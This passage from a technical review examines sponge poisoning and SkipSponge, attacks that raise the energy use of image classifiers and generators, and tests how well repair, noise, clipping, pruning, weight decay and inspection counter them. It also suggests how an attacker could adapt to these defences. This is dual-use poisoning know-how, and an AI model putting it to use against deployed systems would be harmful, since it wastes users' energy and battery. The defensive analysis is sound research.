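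Differences in λ may explain part of the variation. The attack used a λ of 2.5 on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, 5 for ResNet-18 on GTSRB and 10 for VGG-16 on GTSRB. The repair used 2.5 on CelebA and 1 everywhere else. The attacker's λ was therefore equal to the defender's on CelebA, 2.5 times as large on CIFAR-10, and 5 and 10 times as large for the two GTSRB models. The share of the excess that the repair removed falls as this ratio rises. Six models on three datasets cannot establish a cause, particularly as σ varied too. A stronger penalty in the repair might also have reduced the GTSRB models' accuracy too much. But if the pattern is real, an attacker who expects a repair could prepare for it by training with a large λ. Cinà and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

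Some of the accuracy changes are too small to interpret. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so an accuracy near 90 per cent has a sampling error of about 0.3 points. ResNet-18's loss of 0.5 points could therefore be chance, but VGG-16's losses of 2.4 and 2.9 points are less likely to be.

### Whether the repair is worth its cost

Cinà and colleagues do not recommend their own repair. They report that a few epochs of it leave a model that uses more energy or is less accurate than a clean one. A full repair takes as much computation as training a new model, which is too much for a customer who outsourced the training for lack of computing power. They conclude that throwing the poisoned model away is cheaper. They keep this position in the journal version, writing in its abstract that repair "poses prohibitive costs for most users".

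The arithmetic supports them, at least for these models. The repair ran for 100 epochs, as did the original training, and its energy term adds an extra pass through the network for 5 per cent of the samples. The defender must also find workable values of λ and σ, and each combination tried requires another training run. The defender can't simply copy the published settings, because the best σ ranged from 0.001 to 0.000001 across the six models. However, Cinà and colleagues favoured settings that reached low energy and high accuracy in fewer epochs, so some of the repairs may not have needed all 100.

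On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, all four clean models were more accurate than the repaired ones and used less energy. Anyone with enough computing power to run 100 epochs would have done better to start again from random weights. The repaired CelebA models are an exception, but a new model trained with the energy penalty from the start might have matched them. The repair as tested is therefore hard to justify, even for a customer with plenty of computing power.

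The objection that repair takes too much computation is weaker where one model serves many users, because the repair is done once and saves energy on every image. A common rule of thumb is that training on an image takes about three times the computation of classifying it. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 100 epochs of 50,000 images would then take as much computation as 15 million inferences without zero-skipping. The repair lowered the energy ratio by 0.152, so it would save as much energy as it used after roughly 15 million/0.152, or about 100 million images, and the size of the model cancels out of this estimate.

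This assumes that training and inference use the same energy per operation. Training would normally run on a graphics processor, and Cinà and colleagues cite a design for a zero-skipping accelerator that used a tenth of such a processor's energy. That difference raises the break-even point to about a billion images. A camera that classified 1,000 images a day would take about 2,700 years to reach it, and a million such cameras would take one day.

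So a company that ships a classifier in a million devices has good reason to pay for the computation, although by the same calculation, retraining from scratch is slightly better, lowering the ratio by 0.173. A public repository could also correct a model once for everyone who downloads it. Users would have to trust the repository, since whoever runs the repair controls the training and could poison the model again.

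Repair might also beat retraining when the original training took far more computation than 100 epochs on a small dataset. Many developers take a model that someone else trained on a huge collection of images and adapt it to a narrower task. Fine-tuning such a model with an energy penalty could take a small fraction of the computation used in the original training. Cinà and colleagues trained all their models from scratch, which by design made repair take as much computation as training, so their results don't settle this case. The argument also doesn't cover customers who could pay for the computation but outsource because they lack staff with the right skills.

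### Testing energy before accepting a model

A customer needs some reason to suspect a model before paying to repair or replace it. The preprint ends with a call for controls that examine energy consumption as well as accuracy, and such a check is easy for sponge poisoning. The attack raises energy use on ordinary images, so running a few hundred clean images and counting the non-zero activations would be enough, with no need for a trigger or poisoned samples. Counting activations is more reliable than measuring the power draw of an ordinary graphics processor, which might be the same for a poisoned model and a clean one.

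It is much harder to decide what count is too high, since the clean ratio varies with the model and the dataset. In the results from Cinà and colleagues, a single limit of 0.80 would have accepted all six clean models and rejected all 24 poisoned ones (six models, two shares of the updates and two strengths of attack), the lowest of which had a ratio of 0.811. But that limit was chosen after seeing those results, and in other set-ups it would have rejected clean models too, including the ResNet-18 in the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* and the LeakyReLU models that te Lintelo and colleagues trained.

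An attacker who knows the limit can also stay below it by lowering λ. Cinà and colleagues infer this from testing values of λ between 0.1 and 10. Their reasoning is sound, though they give no example with a particular limit.

Even so, the limit restricts what the attacker gains. If the customer accepts nothing above a ratio L and the clean ratio would have been r, the attack cannot raise energy use by more than a factor of L/r on inputs like those in the test. With L at 0.80, the maximum for VGG-16 on CelebA falls from 1.59 to 1.28. For ResNet-18 on GTSRB it falls from 1.30 to 1.04, and a 4% increase is hardly worth an attacker's effort.

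Whether that excess matters depends on the product. Gu and colleagues argue that the same increase in a model's resource use can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, depending partly on how much slack the system has. This suggests basing the limit on the battery or the deadline rather than on a guess at the clean ratio. A customer whose device can tolerate a ratio of 0.90 can refuse any model with a higher one. The contractor may still waste some of the customer's electricity, but the device will work as planned on ordinary inputs.

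A customer who also wants to avoid the waste needs a reference, a model of the same design that a trusted party has trained on the same data. The customer can then set the limit just above the reference's ratio. For VGG-16 on CelebA, a margin of 0.02 would hold the attacker to an increase of about 3 per cent. But the reference costs as much to train as the model the customer ordered, and a customer who has one could deploy it instead.

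A reference model that needs less computation is less informative. Cinà and colleagues cite 2 billion operations per image for ResNet-18 and 20 billion for VGG-16, at a common image size, so using a ResNet-18 as the reference for a VGG-16 would take much less computation. However, ResNet-18's clean ratio was higher than VGG-16's on all three datasets, by 0.046 to 0.060. In the weaker attack on CIFAR-10, the poisoned VGG-16 had a ratio of 0.811, which is 18 per cent above its own clean ratio but only 8 per cent above ResNet-18's. The customer could subtract the usual gap between the two designs if it proved stable, but three datasets are weak evidence that it is.

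The expense is easier to justify when the customer can reuse the reference. A company that has the same model retrained every month on slightly newer data could pay for one trusted run and compare each delivery with it. The customer could also hire two contractors and deploy the model that uses less energy, provided it is accurate enough. This doubles the price, but the customer does not have to work out which contractor was honest, and an attack gets through at full strength only if both contractors carry it out. Either way, the customer has to allow for ordinary differences between honest training runs. Cinà and colleagues give one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so their results don't show how large that allowance should be.

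## Noise, clipping, fine-pruning and weight decay tested against energy attacks

Te Lintelo and colleagues tested treatments that defenders already use against poisoned models, all of which need little or no retraining, on both sponge poisoning and SkipSponge. They left out repair with a reversed energy term, citing the amount of computation that Cinà and colleagues had reported for it. Their study appears to be the most direct test so far of conventional countermeasures against energy attacks.

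### What the treatments had to undo

SkipSponge removes zeros by raising biases in a trained model, so it involves no poisoned training sample. The attacker needs only a few clean images to choose which biases to raise. The attack raised VGG-16's energy use by 3.3 per cent with five CIFAR-10 images and by 4.0 per cent with 500, or 1 per cent of the training set. The attacker raises each bias in small steps and undoes any step that lowers energy use or reduces accuracy too much. The main experiments allowed an accuracy loss of up to 5 percentage points.

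The tests covered 15 pairs of model and task. Eight used the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-18, each on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, handwritten digits (MNIST) and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of object. The other seven used models that produce images. StarGAN changes the apparent age or hair colour of a face, CGAN draws digits, and two kinds of autoencoder compress an image and rebuild it.

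In the usual zero-skipping simulator, SkipSponge raised energy use by 1.4 to 13.1 per cent and sponge poisoning raised it by 0.1 to 38.6 per cent. The stronger attack depended on the kind of model. On the six models that classify colour photographs, sponge poisoning added 13.6 to 38.6 per cent and SkipSponge only 1.4 to 6.5. On the models that produce images, SkipSponge added 4.8 to 13.1 per cent and sponge poisoning at most 7.1.

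### Why a treatment has to reach the biases

In these classifiers, a step called batch normalisation comes just before ReLU. It rescales the values in each channel to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then multiplies them by one learned number and adds another:

$$z=\gamma\,\hat{x}+\beta$$

Here x̂ is the rescaled value, γ (gamma) is the multiplier and β (beta) is the bias that SkipSponge raises. If x̂ follows a bell curve and γ is positive, the share of activations above zero is

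$$p=\Phi(\beta/\gamma)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A channel with β equal to −γ has 16 per cent of its activations above zero. Raising β by half of γ, which was one step of the attack in the main experiments, increases the share to 31 per cent, and a further step increases it to 50. Lowering the firing threshold of a spiking neuron works in much the same way, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos cite an attack that does so by flipping bits in memory.

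Each bias applies to a whole channel, so its influence depends on the channel's size. In a standard VGG-16 given a 32-by-32-pixel image, the first convolutional layer has 64 channels with 1,024 activations each. The last convolutional layer has 512 channels with 4 activations each, which together make up less than 1 per cent of the activations that pass through ReLU. An attacker therefore gains most from editing the first few layers, and te Lintelo and colleagues found that editing deeper ones added almost nothing.

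Defenders normally apply noise, clipping and pruning to the weights of convolutional layers. Random changes to those weights raise some values of z and lower others, so there is no particular reason to expect more zeros. Te Lintelo and colleagues therefore also built adapted versions of the three treatments, which change only the biases that feed the ReLU layers, and only lower them. These versions assume the defender knows how SkipSponge works.

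### Noise and clipping

The case for adding noise comes from earlier work on backdoors, which found that networks tolerate random changes to their parameters but backdoors planted through small parameter changes do not. Te Lintelo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the convolutional weights and increased its strength until accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent. They started again from the attacked model at each strength and averaged the results of five runs. In the adapted version, they added only negative noise, and only to the biases.

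Clipping limits the range of a layer's parameters, on the theory that an attack that raises parameters will leave some unusually large. The range started just wide enough to hold every value in the layer and was narrowed until accuracy had again dropped by 5 per cent. The adapted version capped only positive biases.

The table gives the energy increase that remained on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. It includes adapted fine-pruning for comparison.

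| Treatment | SkipSponge (%) | Sponge poisoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 32.6 |
| Noise on convolutional weights | 4.1 | 32.4 |
| Negative noise on biases | 0.4 | 32.3 |
| Clipping of convolutional weights | 4.2 | 32.9 |
| Clipping of positive biases | 1.5 | 32.3 |
| Adapted fine-pruning | 1.9 | 31.6 |

Adding noise to the convolutional weights failed against both attacks, changing the energy increase by no more than half a percentage point in either direction on every model that has such weights. Clipping those weights was nearly as ineffective on the classifiers and sometimes made the energy increase larger. For sponge-poisoned VGG-16 on MNIST, it rose from 8.9 to 10.4 per cent.

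The adapted versions did much better against SkipSponge, but not on every model. The next table shows the energy increase before and after applying each one.

| Model and task | SkipSponge (%) | After negative noise | After clipping | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, age | 4.8 | 2.1 | −2.2 | 1.3 |
| StarGAN, hair colour | 5.3 | 2.4 | −1.9 | 1.2 |
| CGAN, MNIST | 4.9 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
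| Autoencoder, MNIST | 13.1 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Variational autoencoder, MNIST | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Variational autoencoder, CIFAR-10 | 8.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| VGG-16, MNIST | 11.8 | 11.2 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| VGG-16, traffic signs | 6.5 | 3.9 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 3.3 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
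| ResNet-18, MNIST | 6.7 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.0 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 3.6 | 2.0 | −1.3 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 is one of the most favourable cases. Negative noise and clipping each removed at least half of the energy increase in only five of the 15 rows, and fine-pruning did so in four. The treatments were also least effective where the attack had raised energy most. In the four rows with the largest increases, negative noise removed less than a tenth of the total increase. Three of those four rows are MNIST models, and te Lintelo and colleagues do not explain the pattern.

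The adapted defence, which clips biases, did not always work better than ordinary clipping of convolutional weights. On the variational autoencoder with CIFAR-10, clipping the weights cut SkipSponge's effect from 8.7 to 5.6 per cent, while clipping the biases cut it only to 7.5. Weight clipping also worked better against both attacks on the plain autoencoder with CIFAR-10. The rule that a defence must alter the biases therefore holds well for classifiers but less well for autoencoders.

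The negative numbers in the table mean that the treated model used less energy than the clean one. Lowering biases produces more zeros in any ReLU network, whether or not someone has attacked it. Te Lintelo and colleagues did not apply the treatments to clean models, so part of each reduction may be a saving that the treatment would also produce in an unattacked model, while lowering its accuracy.

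The stopping rule implies that noise and clipping lower accuracy by up to 5 per cent, although no accuracies are reported for them. If the limit is 5 points below the attacked model, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 would have fallen from 91 per cent when clean to 89 under SkipSponge and about 84 after treatment. Few customers would give up 5 points of accuracy to recover 3.6 points of energy. The treatments need no retraining, however, only labelled images for checking accuracy.

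### Fine-pruning with a short retraining

Te Lintelo and colleagues rejected standard fine-pruning without testing it, reasoning that pruning the last convolutional layer cannot undo an energy increase in earlier ones. This argument is convincing for VGG-16, where few of the activations come from the last layer. However, it applies only to where fine-pruning prunes, and *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* (2025) reports that pruning is effective on small sensor models.

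The adapted version set a growing share of the positive biases ahead of the ReLU layers to zero until accuracy had dropped by 5 per cent. It left negative biases alone, since raising them to zero would have increased activity. The model was then retrained for only 5 per cent of the original number of epochs, because a customer who outsources training is unlikely to pay for more.

Against SkipSponge, this gave the best results in the study because the retraining recovered the accuracy. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 87 to 91 per cent, one point below the clean model's, while its energy increase fell from 3.0 to 0.8 per cent. All eight classifiers ended at least as accurate as they had been under attack, and six used less energy. However, accuracy sometimes recovered without a matching fall in energy use. On traffic signs, ResNet-18 returned to its clean accuracy of 93 per cent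 but still used 3.8 per cent more energy than the clean model.

StarGAN has no accuracy to measure, so te Lintelo and colleagues compared each output with the clean model's output for the same face. They used a structural similarity index, which compares the textures of two images and reaches 100 when they are identical. On the age task, adapted fine-pruning cut the energy increase from 4.8 to 1.3 per cent, but similarity fell from 95 to 84. On the hair-colour task, similarity fell from 95 to 80. The researchers conclude that the treated model is unusable, and show blurred, oversaturated faces as evidence.

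That conclusion is firmer for hair colour than for age. The faces te Lintelo and colleagues show had a similarity of 80 or lower. Sponge poisoning alone had reduced StarGAN's similarity to 84, and they describe those images as largely free of noticeable defects. A low score also means only that an image differs from the clean model's, not necessarily that it is worse. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that the adapted defences ruin the attacked models' performance, but in the final version they limited this to "some cases", which fits the classifier results better.

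The three adapted treatments did little to reduce the energy increase in sponge-poisoned classifiers. Across eight classifiers, they removed no more than an eighth of the increase in 22 of 24 results. Both exceptions came from clipping on MNIST, where the energy increase fell from 8.9 to 0.1 per cent for VGG-16 and from 6.4 to 4.1 per cent for ResNet-18. Fine-pruning made two of the models much less accurate. VGG-16's accuracy on traffic signs dropped from 74 to 51 per cent, while its energy increase stayed at 25.8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy dropped to 75 per cent from either 89 or 86 per cent, as the published tables disagree on the starting point.

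Te Lintelo and colleagues think that correcting the biases undoes only part of sponge poisoning because the attack changes all of a model's parameters. The batch normalisation formula suggests how this could work. The bell curve is an assumption, and training with an energy term may produce a different shape. Suppose a channel takes the value 1 nine times and −9 once. The average is zero, as batch normalisation requires, yet 90 per cent of the values are positive even with a bias of zero. The convolutional weights would then cause the missing zeros.

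Alternatively, the biases may matter, but a sponge-poisoned network may depend on them so heavily that its accuracy drops too far before they have changed much. The traffic-sign result counts against this, because the treatment badly disrupted that model and saved no energy. A clearer test would be to keep lowering the biases past the 5 per cent limit and see whether energy use ever falls.

These results also suggest that an attacker who expects a customer to clip or prune biases could edit the convolutional weights as well, which would make SkipSponge more like sponge poisoning. Te Lintelo and colleagues adapted the defences to the attack but did not test an attacker who adapts to those defences. Gu and colleagues find that nearly all work on latency defences also lacks such tests.

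### Weight decay

With weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, each training step becomes

$$w\leftarrow(1-\alpha\lambda)\,w-\alpha\nabla L$$

where α is again the step size and λ is now the strength of the decay, not the weight on an energy term. Te Lintelo and colleagues retrained attacked models for 5 per cent of the original epochs at six strengths between 0.00000001 and 1. The original training had used 0.0005.

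At the step size of 0.1 used to train the CIFAR-10 models, a weight-decay strength of 1 shrinks every parameter by 10 per cent per step. With about 98 steps per epoch, a parameter would shrink almost to zero within one epoch unless the task loss counteracted the decay. At a strength of 0.01, such a parameter would shrink by about 9 per cent per epoch, and at the weakest setting the shrinkage would be too small to measure.

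Strong weight decay reduced the energy effect of both attacks and sometimes removed it, but accuracy fell whenever the energy effect did. Te Lintelo and colleagues explain that the penalty acts on all parameters, including those the attack didn't change, and that the changes are too large for the model to converge again in so few epochs. Longer retraining might help, but the extra epochs and the search for a suitable decay strength would also use energy.

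At the weakest settings, weight decay has almost no effect, so the model is essentially retraining on clean data. If energy use fell only where accuracy also fell, then a short retraining that preserves accuracy does not restore the zeros. When adapted fine-pruning did restore them, the pruning was probably responsible, and the retraining then repaired the accuracy.

Weight decay is poorly suited to restoring zero activations because it does not specifically encourage them. If it shrinks β and γ by the same factor, β/γ stays the same, and so does the share of positive activations. Zeros return only if weight decay and the task loss together happen to reduce that share, and they can increase it instead. At a strength of 1, weight decay increased the energy use of sponge-poisoned models on CIFAR-10, though by then the models were too inaccurate to be useful. A penalty on only the positive biases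 would be more precise. Te Lintelo and colleagues adapted their other treatments in that way, but did not adapt weight decay.

### Inspecting activations and biases

A customer might instead inspect a model before use and reject it if something looks wrong. Te Lintelo and colleagues examined two signals on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, the share of positive activations in each layer and the average bias in each of the 13 batch normalisation layers.

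Sponge poisoning stands out on the first signal because it raises the share in every layer. SkipSponge left the share unchanged in some layers and raised it by only a few points in others, so a customer comparing the profiles layer by layer could easily miss it.

The comparison would be more sensitive if it accounted for the size of each layer. In the first layer, a rise of 5 percentage points means about 3,300 more non-zero activations per image, which is more than the last convolutional layer produces in total, yet it looks trivial on a chart of percentages by layer. A total over the whole network, or the energy ratio itself, would give the early layers their proper weight. Even so, a 4 per cent increase is hard to recognise without a clean model to compare with.

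The second signal is the average bias in each layer. In every layer, the average under SkipSponge was closer to the clean model's than the average under sponge poisoning. Te Lintelo and colleagues take this as evidence that SkipSponge is harder to detect. It probably is, but the comparison favours SkipSponge because its model is an edited copy of the clean model, while the sponge-poisoned model comes from a separate training run. The researchers acknowledge that training from scratch probably explains the large differences. A second clean model, trained separately, would also have had different biases. The comparison doesn't include one, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to the attack.

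Averages also hide the kind of edit that SkipSponge makes. If an attacker raised 8 of the 64 biases in the first layer by 0.4 each, the layer's average would rise by only 0.05. A defender could find the edited channels more easily by comparing each bias with its value in a trusted copy and looking for large increases.

Whether a trusted copy exists depends on how the attack arrived. Te Lintelo and colleagues describe an insider who edits a company's own models. That company could keep a checksum of each finished model, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone edited a bias. They also describe a contractor who trains the model, and a stranger who downloads a public model, adjusts it and uploads the result. The contractor's customer has no earlier file to check against, and the stranger's customer expects the file to differ from the original.

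### A small increase that is hard to notice

Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that SkipSponge's modest effect is partly an advantage to the attacker, because an attack that nobody notices can go on for longer. They also tested its stealth in a user study with StarGAN, where participants judged the SkipSponge image closer to the clean model's output than the sponge-poisoned one in about 87 per cent of comparisons. This is unsurprising, since SkipSponge had kept similarity at 95, against 84 for sponge poisoning. Because participants were choosing between two attacks, the study does not establish whether anyone would notice SkipSponge on its own.

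For classifiers, the argument is weakest on accuracy. With the 5-point limit, SkipSponge lowered accuracy by the full 5 points on seven of the eight classifiers. ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet fell from 57 to 52 per cent accuracy while using 1.4 per cent more energy, and the lost accuracy would matter more to its owner than the extra electricity. Both MNIST classifiers fell from 99 to 94 per cent, a conspicuous loss on such an easy task.

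A stricter limit on accuracy loss makes SkipSponge harder to notice but also weaker. Te Lintelo and colleagues reran it on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, allowing it to reduce accuracy by only one point, as much as sponge poisoning had. It then raised energy use by 2.1 per cent, compared with 22.6 per cent for sponge poisoning. It would have to go unnoticed for almost 11 times as long to waste as much energy.

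If a device runs for 24 hours on a charge and spends half its energy on inference, a 2.1 per cent increase in inference energy shortens its battery life by 15 minutes, and a 22.6 per cent increase shortens it by almost two and a half hours. The smaller increase might matter to a company that pays for millions of inferences a day, and te Lintelo and colleagues name cloud services as a possible target. But such a company would lose money only if its processors saved energy by skipping zeros.

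## Pruning sensor models for battery-powered devices

Engineers routinely prune the models they put on watches and sensors, because a smaller network needs less memory and energy. If pruning also countered sponge poisoning, it would protect these devices with little extra work. *Sponge Attacks on Sensing AI* tests this defence on models that recognise a person's activity from motion data. According to Gu and colleagues' summary, pruning reduced the energy overhead from about 4 times to about 1.3 times, but also reduced accuracy. For comparison, the largest energy increase Cinà and colleagues achieved with sponge poisoning was 1.57 times.

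### The sensing experiment

The researchers trained a small network for 100 epochs on each of two public datasets of smartphone accelerometer and gyroscope readings, UCI HAR and MotionSense. They kept 20 per cent of the data for testing. For the attack, they applied the usual sponge-poisoning objective, with λ at 1 and σ at 0.00001, to either 10 per cent or all of the training samples. A contractor could alter every training step this way, but a single participant in federated learning could not.

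After training, the researchers pruned 10 to 50 per cent of each network, either by setting individual small weights to zero (weight pruning) or by removing whole neurons and their connections (neuron pruning). They compared accuracy, energy use and latency across clean and poisoned models, with and without pruning. They present the measurements as charts and describe them as follows.

| Change to the model | Accuracy | Energy and latency |
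|---|---|---|
| Poisoning 10% of samples | Fell significantly on both datasets | Rose |
| Poisoning all samples | Higher than with 10% poisoned | Rose further |
| Pruning 10% of neurons | Comparable | Fell significantly |
| Pruning more | Fell, especially with neuron pruning | Kept falling in clean and poisoned models alike |

Weight pruning preserved accuracy better than neuron pruning and also reduced latency more.

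### How removing parameters saves energy

Each multiplication in a layer pairs an activation with a weight. Suppose a chip skips the multiplication if either is zero. If the zeros fall independently, the share of multiplications left is a × w, where a is the share of non-zero activations and w the share of non-zero weights. Take a clean model with a = 0.6 and a poisoned one with a = 0.9:

- Before pruning, w is 1, so the models do 60 and 90 per cent of the multiplications.
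- After half the weights are gone, w is 0.5, so they do 30 and 45 per cent.

Pruning has halved the poisoned model's extra work, from 30 percentage points to 15, which saves battery power. But the model still does 1.5 times as much work as a clean model pruned the same way.

At least one commercial chip, Samsung's Exynos 9820, has a neural processor that saves energy by skipping zero weights. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* cites figures showing that with three-quarters of the weights at zero, the processor's efficiency rose from 3.6 trillion to 11.5 trillion operations per second per watt. Sponge poisoning does not directly affect this saving.

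Neuron pruning can save energy even on hardware that doesn't skip multiplications by zero, provided the software builds smaller matrices. Removing half the neurons in each of two neighbouring layers leaves a quarter of the multiplications between them.

Pruning would undo the attack only if it removed the attack's extra activity faster than it removed useful activity. It might, because the attack also rewards faint activations, and a neuron that is always faintly active probably matters little to the model's output. But the attack can also work through neurons that the task needs. For example, a neuron might help to recognise walking and normally be inactive when the wearer sits. If the attack keeps it active in both cases, pruning it saves energy but makes walking harder to recognise.

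Fine-pruning, a defence against backdoors, removes neurons that are inactive on clean data. This saves almost no energy on a chip that already skips zero activations. Pruning for efficiency instead removes active parts of the network that seem dispensable, and it does not require distinguishing the attacker's changes from ordinary ones.

### The fourfold increase

Gu and colleagues cite the conference version of the sensing study for their two figures, but neither figure appears in the preprint's text. A fourfold rise in energy use from lost activation sparsity would also require a clean energy ratio of 0.25 or less, meaning that zero-skipping had been saving at least three-quarters of the energy.

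It is hard to see how a sponge attack could quadruple the work of a small sensor model, because sensor readings are rarely exactly zero and the first layer can skip few multiplications. For example, a fully connected network with 561 inputs, the number of precomputed features in UCI HAR, followed by layers of 128, 64 and 6 neurons, performs 80,384 multiplications, of which 71,808 are in the first layer. Even if every later activation were zero, the network would still perform 89 per cent of its multiplications, so an attack could add at most 12 per cent. The limit would differ for other designs, but a fourfold increase would need a network that does most of its work after the first layer and whose activations there are normally almost all zero.

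The hardware makes the figure even harder to explain. The researchers ran the models on a desktop computer with an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti SUPER graphics card, not on a wearable or a zero-skipping simulator. Such cards generally do not skip scattered zeros. The researchers estimated energy with CodeCarbon, a software package that tracks a computer's energy use while a program runs. A modern graphics card could do the arithmetic for a few thousand inputs to the example network in well under a millisecond, so most of the measured time and energy would come from moving data and starting the program's operations, which the attack does not change.

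The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They call the differences in energy "marginal" and attribute some readings of zero to the precision of CodeCarbon. They also retrained the same models several times, so the clean baseline started from slightly different values in different runs. A ratio is unreliable under these conditions because a tiny absolute change can look like a fourfold increase when the clean reading is close to zero. Gu and colleagues' own rule is to report the absolute increase instead of a ratio when the normal value is zero or near it.

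The study also reports, without explanation, that weight pruning gave lower latency than removing neurons, which is another warning sign. Setting scattered weights to zero normally leaves the matrices the same size, so an ordinary graphics card does as much computation as before. Removing neurons can shrink the matrices, so it should be faster. Fixed overheads or measurement noise could have produced both this result and the factor of 4.

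### The clean pruned model as a control

Even with perfect measurements, a fall from 4 to 1.3 would not show that pruning had removed the attack's effect, because the figures depend on which clean model is the baseline. If C and S are the energy of the clean and poisoned models, and C′ and S′ are their energy after pruning, then the attack's relative effect is S/C before pruning and S′/C′ afterwards. The ratio S′/C, which compares the pruned poisoned model with the unpruned clean one, also includes the energy that pruning saves in any model.

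In the example network, removing half the neurons from the two hidden layers leaves 38,144 multiplications, 47 per cent of the original number. If energy use were proportional to the number of multiplications, this would reduce an overhead of 4, measured against the unpruned clean model, to about 1.9, even if pruning did nothing specific to the attack. A general energy saving of 67.5 per cent would explain the whole fall from 4 to 1.3. Gu and colleagues do not state which baseline they used for the 1.3.

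The sensing study also pruned clean models, which is the right control, and their energy use and latency fell too. However, the text does not report S′/C′ or how far the gap between clean and poisoned models closed. The experiment therefore supports only the weaker claim that pruned models of both kinds appeared to use less energy on this computer. A firmer test would run all four models on the intended device for long enough to measure power draw reliably, then compare S/C with S′/C′. It would also need to report accuracy, since pruning may damage a poisoned model more than a clean one.

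### Measurements on phones

Two groups published phone measurements of sponge poisoning in 2023, and they disagree about which phones are more vulnerable. In the one-page conference paper *Poster*, Paul and Kourtellis (2023) tested a Nexus 5 and a Samsung S20. They trained ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on CIFAR-10, then converted the models to a format for phones. They ran at least 2,000 images per test on a fully charged phone with the screen off, and repeated each set-up 20 times.

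Paul and Kourtellis report that inference took 13 per cent longer and batteries drained 15 per cent faster on average over the whole experiment, although other work sometimes quotes the battery figure as a result for low-end phones. The effect was marked on the Nexus 5 and smaller on the S20, so they concluded that low-end devices are more vulnerable. They do not explain the mechanism. It is unlikely to be the loss of zero-skipping, because the Nexus 5 came out in 2013, several years before phone chips gained dedicated hardware for neural networks.

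*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, then a new phone chip, with the older Snapdragon 845, and finds the newer one more affected. The experiments ran MobileNetV2 and its successor MobileNetV3 for 100 passes through the test images, with the phones in flight mode and at minimum brightness.

The table shows the strongest attack tested on each pair. Battery use was measured with Google's Battery Historian tool and covers the whole run. Power and time exclude the first ten passes, when the phone's temperature had not yet settled. The last column is power multiplied by time.

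| Chip and model | Battery used, clean → poisoned (%) | Power (W) | Time (s) | Change in energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16 → 21 | 6.32 → 7.08 | 2,229 → 2,033 | +2% |
| 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16 → 20 | 6.99 → 6.89 | 1,620 → 1,626 | −1% |
| 845, MobileNetV3 | 16 → 18 | 3.40 → 3.45 | 1,442 → 1,416 | −0.4% |
| 845, MobileNetV2 | 14 → 16 | 3.39 → 3.28 | 1,157 → 1,208 | +1% |

The two kinds of measurement conflict. Poisoning increased consumption on the newer chip by 25 to 31 per cent when measured by battery percentage, but changed energy use by no more than 2 per cent on either chip when measured by current and voltage. On the newer chip, the poisoned MobileNetV3 drew 12 per cent more power but finished 9 per cent sooner, so its total energy use barely changed. Including the first ten passes makes little difference.

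Neither measurement is precise. The battery percentages are whole numbers, the current readings come from the phone's battery sensor, and the phone slows down when hot. The researchers draw no firm conclusion for the older chip. But the readings offer little support for the claim that newer accelerators make a phone more vulnerable.

No later phone measurements seem to have settled the disagreement, and later work has turned to other hardware. *EvoWeight* (2025) concerns accelerators built on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a designer can reconfigure. Gu and colleagues report that this attack raised the power consumption of honest participants in federated learning without affecting accuracy.

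Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, might be part of the reason that effects on phones are small. If a phone stores activations between 0 and 6 in 8 bits, the stored values are about 0.024 apart, and anything below 0.012 rounds to zero. With σ at 0.000001, as in the Snapdragon experiments, an activation of 0.01 already gives the attacker 99 per cent of the maximum reward, but quantisation would round it to zero. This is only a conjecture, and an attacker could respond by choosing a larger σ. Gu and colleagues also describe an attack through inputs that still worked after small activations were removed.

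### The effect on a battery

A large percentage increase in energy use may still be a small amount of energy if the model is tiny. Raptis and Stratigopoulos use a figure of 23.6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation for Intel's Loihi chip. At that rate, the example sensor network would use about 1.9 microjoules per inference. If it ran once a second, a fourfold increase would add about half a joule a day. A 300 milliamp-hour watch battery holds roughly 4,200 joules. Even if the true energy per operation were a hundred times higher, the attack would use an extra 1 per cent or so of the battery each day.

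Sponge attacks can waste more energy on larger models. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* estimates that sponge poisoning adds up to 2 millijoules per image to the energy used by the image classifiers it tested. At one image per second, that is about 170 joules a day, or 4 per cent of the same watch battery's capacity. At 30 images per second, the extra energy used in a day would exceed the battery's full capacity.

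### An attacker who expects pruning

An attacker who knows that the customer will prune the model could simulate the pruning during training and reward only the activity that survives it. The attacker could also spread the task across many neurons, so that the customer can remove few of them without losing accuracy. Whether either approach would work is unknown. The sensing study tested only one value each of λ and σ and did not include an attacker who prepared for pruning, and Gu and colleagues report that pruning has not been evaluated against adaptive latency attacks.

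Neuron pruning does cap the number of multiplications that such an attacker can force. If pruning leaves a share s of the original multiplications, the pruned model can perform no more than that share, even when every remaining activation is non-zero. If s is below r, the energy ratio of the clean unpruned model, the pruned model uses less energy than the clean unpruned one, to the extent that energy follows the number of multiplications. In the example network, removing half the hidden neurons gives an s of 0.47, well below the network's minimum r of 0.89.

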